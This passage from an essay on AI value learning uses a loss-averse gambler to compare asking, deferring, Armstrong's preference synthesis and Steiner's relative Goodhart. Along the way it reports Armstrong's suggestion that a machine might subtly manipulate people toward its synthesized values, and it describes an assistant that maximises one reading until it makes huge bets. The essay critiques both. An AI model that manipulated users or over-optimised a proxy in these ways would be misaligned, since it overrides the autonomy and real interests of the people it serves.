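The obvious alternative is to ask. If loss aversion really is a value or a bias and the assistant doesn't know which, we can calculate what a question is worth. Suppose it costs the gambler the equivalent of $2 in time and annoyance, the answer is always correct, and w is 0.5. Half the time the answer is "bias" and the assistant accepts for +25, and half the time it is "value" and the assistant declines. Asking is worth

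0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 = 10.5,

compared with 0 for acting without asking. With these figures, asking pays whenever w is between 0.08 and 0.92. It never pays for the 250/100 gamble, because no answer would change the decision. The answers don't have to be perfect, either. At w = 0.5 the question is still worth $2 if the gambler answers correctly more than 58% of the time.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves more general results about when a system should consult someone. In the model, a robot learns from some of a person's past choices and finds an action that might improve on what the person is doing now. The robot tries to do what is best for the person, and it can carry out the action, do nothing, or defer to them. Deferring is always optimal if the robot is uncertain what the person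 wants and the person never makes mistakes, and never optimal if the robot has no uncertainty and the person makes random mistakes. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred.

This is a good reason to build systems that track their uncertainty, but it doesn't help with the gambler. Benavoli and colleagues model mistakes as random noise, while the gambler's doubling of losses, if it is a mistake, is always in the same direction. Suppose the gambler accepts the 150/100 gamble 8% of the time on either reading. Deferring is then worth 0.08 × (25 − 50w). At w = 0.2 that is 1.2, compared with 15 for accepting, and at w = 0.8 it is −1.2, compared with 0 for declining. Because the gambler chooses the same way on either reading, the assistant can't learn which reading is right by deferring. An assistant that lets the gambler decide needs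 a different justification, such as the gambler's right to run their own life.

A person may have two sets of preferences, a bold one on which the 150/100 gamble is worth +25 and a cautious one on which it is worth −25. If forced to choose, they may weigh the two differently each time, and so accept the gamble one day and refuse it the next. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational person who chooses this way will look to the robot like someone who makes random mistakes. The robot may then be less willing to defer to them, although they have made no mistake.

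Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they cannot compare two options. The robot then learns several sets of preferences and treats one option as better only if it dominates the other across all of them. This restores the earlier result that deferring to a rational person is never a worse option. Developers usually make raters pick one of two chatbot responses, so the group concludes that current alignment methods are "flawed from the start". That verdict is sweeping, since developers could reduce the problem by adding a "can't compare" button. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) supports the underlying point, arguing that a single utility function leaves out the possibility that some values have no common measure.

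Incomplete preferences have the same drawback as requiring agreement, because Benavoli and colleagues' robot remains undecided and takes no action when neither option dominates. Their remedy also fits the torn gambler better than the original one, who refuses steadily and would probably never press the button. The original gambler may not feel the conflict, which is between two interpretations of their choices. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, argues that choosing between conflicting values is itself a case of choosing under indeterminacy. If so, the torn gambler is in the same position as Alpha and has to make up their own mind.

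### Asking when the answer settles the matter

If there is no fact about whether the gambler's loss aversion is a value, the figure of 10.5 is meaningless, because it relied on a 50% chance that the answer would turn out to be "bias". Asking can still be useful, because the answer may settle the question. When a vet asks the name of a new puppy that doesn't have one yet, the owner can choose a name on the spot, and it becomes the puppy's name because the owner has the authority to give it one.

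The gambler could decide how heavily to weigh their losses in the same way. The assistant has to ask how it should count losses from now on, because if it asked only about this bet, another refusal would fit both readings. If the gambler says "count them once", it accepts the 150/100 gamble and others like it, and if they say "double", it declines them. A single $2 question can therefore settle hundreds of bets consistently. The gambler should also be able to change the answer later, though probably not right after losing $100.

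An answer like this deserves authority only if it is really the gambler's, but whoever words the question can influence it. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong imagines someone who has never thought about liposuction. They will come to oppose it if the first description they hear begins "lazy people can cheat by...", but will have no objection if it begins "efficient people can optimise by...". An assistant could ask the gambler, "Shall I stop fear from costing you money?" or "Shall I risk your savings more often?" A company that earned a commission on each bet would have a reason to prefer the first question.

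Indeterminacy makes this kind of manipulation harder to identify. If the gambler had a true value, we could object that a slanted question had produced the wrong answer. Without one, neither wording produces a wrong answer, even though the answers differ, so we have to object to the method instead. Armstrong proposes averaging the views the person would reach in futures where they form them naturally, without undue influence from the machine. If the person would end up firmly opposed to liposuction in half of those futures and indifferent in the rest, the machine would give their opposition half weight. Armstrong admits that the proposal depends on a definition of "natural" futures that does not yet exist.

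Armstrong also notices another problem with the average. The person will live in only one of those futures, and will be either firmly opposed or indifferent, but the machine will keep acting as if they were halfway between. If the person wants the machine to share their values, the machine has a reason to nudge them towards the halfway view.

A simpler safeguard would be to ask the gambler both questions, some time apart, and treat the matter as settled only if the answers agree. This would catch the cruder kinds of slanting. But some people would give conflicting answers, and the assistant would then be no closer to settling the matter.

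### Armstrong's adequate compromise

In a larger programme, Armstrong tries to get past such deadlocks by combining everything a person cares about into one reward function. Armstrong builds it from "partial preferences", which are preferences people have, within their own mental pictures of a situation, between two possibilities that differ in one respect. Wishing to be rich rather than poor is an example. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these as a person's preferences is a normative assumption. The aim is to construct a set of values for the person, since Armstrong doesn't expect to discover one.

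In *Resolving human values*, Armstrong asks only that the result be "adequate". It must not lead to outcomes the person would now regard as disastrous, and anything they value strongly must strongly influence the result, unless their other values point strongly the other way. Armstrong prefers adequacy to elegance because elegant theories, such as the theory that only pleasure matters, tend to discard most of what people care about.

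The method gives each preference a weight and adds up the results. People also have preferences about their preferences, and these raise or lower the weights. Suppose the gambler's extra dislike of losses has a weight of 0.7, where 0 means counting losses once and 1 means counting them double. The 150/100 gamble is then worth 25 − 50 × 0.7 = −10, and the assistant declines it. But if the gambler also wants to be less afraid of losing, and this lowers the weight to 0.4, the gamble is worth 25 − 50 × 0.4 = +5, and the assistant accepts.

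The procedure can lower a preference's weight to zero but not below it. Armstrong's reason is that someone who says "I'm not worried about my weight" is rejecting the wish to be slim, not wishing to be fat. Similarly, a gambler who completely disowned their loss aversion would want the assistant to count losses once, not ignore them. Unlike in Frankfurt's account, a wish about one's own wishes doesn't automatically take priority over other wishes, so a vague desire to be bolder might hardly change the result.

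The method averages again, but with weights that come from the gambler, which is an improvement if someone can measure them. Armstrong concedes that the construction involves arbitrary choices, and hopes that all reasonable versions will at least avoid disaster. That hope is more plausible for large questions than for small ones. No sensible set of weights would have the assistant bet the gambler's house, but if the wish to be less afraid lowered the weight by 0.1 instead of 0.3, the 150/100 gamble would be worth −5 and the assistant would decline. The synthesis could therefore protect the gambler from catastrophe and still treat their loss aversion arbitrarily. After working through a simple example in *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong thought there might be a cleaner way to combine the preferences.

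Charlie Steiner, who also works on value learning, likes the programme better than most but doubts that it can work as written. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner compares it to early work on image recognition, where researchers spent years designing features by hand before much larger models with hardly any hand-designed parts did better. Steiner suspects that much of the difficulty lies in extracting the partial preferences, a step the plan leaves mostly unexplained. To work out that the gambler's dislike of losses has a weight of 0.7, a machine would already need to understand very well how people think about themselves.

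Steiner also distrusts using preferences about preferences to adjust the weights, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them. A commenter suggested a simpler plan, in which the machine could find every reasonable way to generalise from what a person has said, invent cases where these generalisations disagree, and keep asking the person about those cases. Steiner replied that people often give hasty and contradictory answers about unfamiliar situations, and can't reliably tell a machine what they value even when it prompts them. This seems too pessimistic about a $150 bet, which the gambler can easily imagine, but is more convincing about the distant future, Steiner's main concern.

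Finally, people may reject the result because a machine produced it. Armstrong calls this the "You're not the boss of me!" problem. The gambler might hear that losses matter 1.4 times as much to them as gains and insist on some other figure out of pride. In the later research agenda, Armstrong suggested involving people in the construction so that they would be more willing to accept the result. He also raised the possibility that, if the result seemed safe enough, we might want the machine to manipulate people subtly towards it. A commenter replied that anyone who found out would trust the machine less and rebel more. That is a good practical objection, but a more basic one is that the gambler's agreement would no longer be evidence that the synthesis had got their values right.

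### Checking readings against one another

Steiner's approach starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure of what you want often stops tracking it once you try hard to maximise the measure. Steiner's *Goodhart* mentions dolphins that are rewarded for each piece of rubbish they bring and learn to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. Researchers in value learning worry that a machine will similarly learn a good approximation to what people want, pursue it with great skill, and produce an outcome that scores well on the approximation but is terrible for them.

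That worry assumes that people have true values for the approximation to miss, but Steiner, like Armstrong, thinks they do not. We can still compare the values we infer in different ways. In this "relative" version of Goodhart's law, the danger is that a machine will optimize so hard for one interpretation of a person's values that the result is bad under other reasonable interpretations.

The gambler's assistant could easily do this. Suppose it uses only the bias reading and can choose the size of the bet. Bigger bets always score higher on that reading, so it bets $100,000 to win $150,000. That bet is worth +25,000 on the bias reading and −25,000 on the value reading. The two readings differed by 50 on the original bet and now differ by 50,000, because the assistant has been choosing the bets on which they disagree most.

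Averaging the interpretations is a poor defence because one extreme score can outweigh all the others. In an example of Steiner's, a machine has ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so the machine serves the meal. Going by the average would be reasonable if one model were true and we did not know which. But if all ten are ways of describing the same person, Steiner sees no need to treat them like rival hypotheses, and would give more weight to the pessimistic ones. Most people would not want a machine to act on the one account of them that gives an absurdly high score. For the gambler, this means sticking to bets like the 250/100 gamble, which both readings favour.

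The obvious drawback is that this approach makes a system cautious. A commenter pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, particularly if we want machines to invent new technologies, and a rule against unfamiliar options gives no guidance there. Steiner also accepts that the approach is circular. People's preferences about how a machine should model them help determine which interpretations count, but the machine has to model people to learn those preferences. This circularity is tolerable if most starting points lead to similar results, but nobody has shown that they do.

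Comparing readings also cannot reveal a mistake that they all share. If every model left out the gambler's regret at seeing the coin come up heads, the models could all agree and still mislead the assistant. When two readings conflict, the comparison shows only that something is unsettled. Steiner lists the remaining problems, including how to compare preferences between models that describe the world in different terms.

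### What AI companies tell their models to do

AI companies have to give their models instructions in the meantime. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic distinguishes what users want right now from their deeper goals, and asks Claude to consider their long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate interests. It treats people's reliance on Claude as acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to avoid paternalism. OpenAI, in its Model Spec, tells its models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking too many questions. It also forbids them to flatter users or steer them to serve the model's own agenda.

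Asking what users would endorse on reflection gives no answer if the gambler, like the philosopher who takes heroin, could reach either conclusion. Respect for the gambler's decisions more clearly implies that the system should decline the bet, as the gambler asked.

A chatbot following either company's rules would probably do that, and might mention that the gambler is passing up an average of $25 each time. This is a sensible way to handle a single bet. Responding is harder if the gambler asks what the chatbot would do in their place, because any direct answer favours one reading. A human adviser who leans one way affects a few dozen clients, but a chatbot that gives the same answer to millions of people could push a large number of them in the same direction, many of whom have no settled view of their own.
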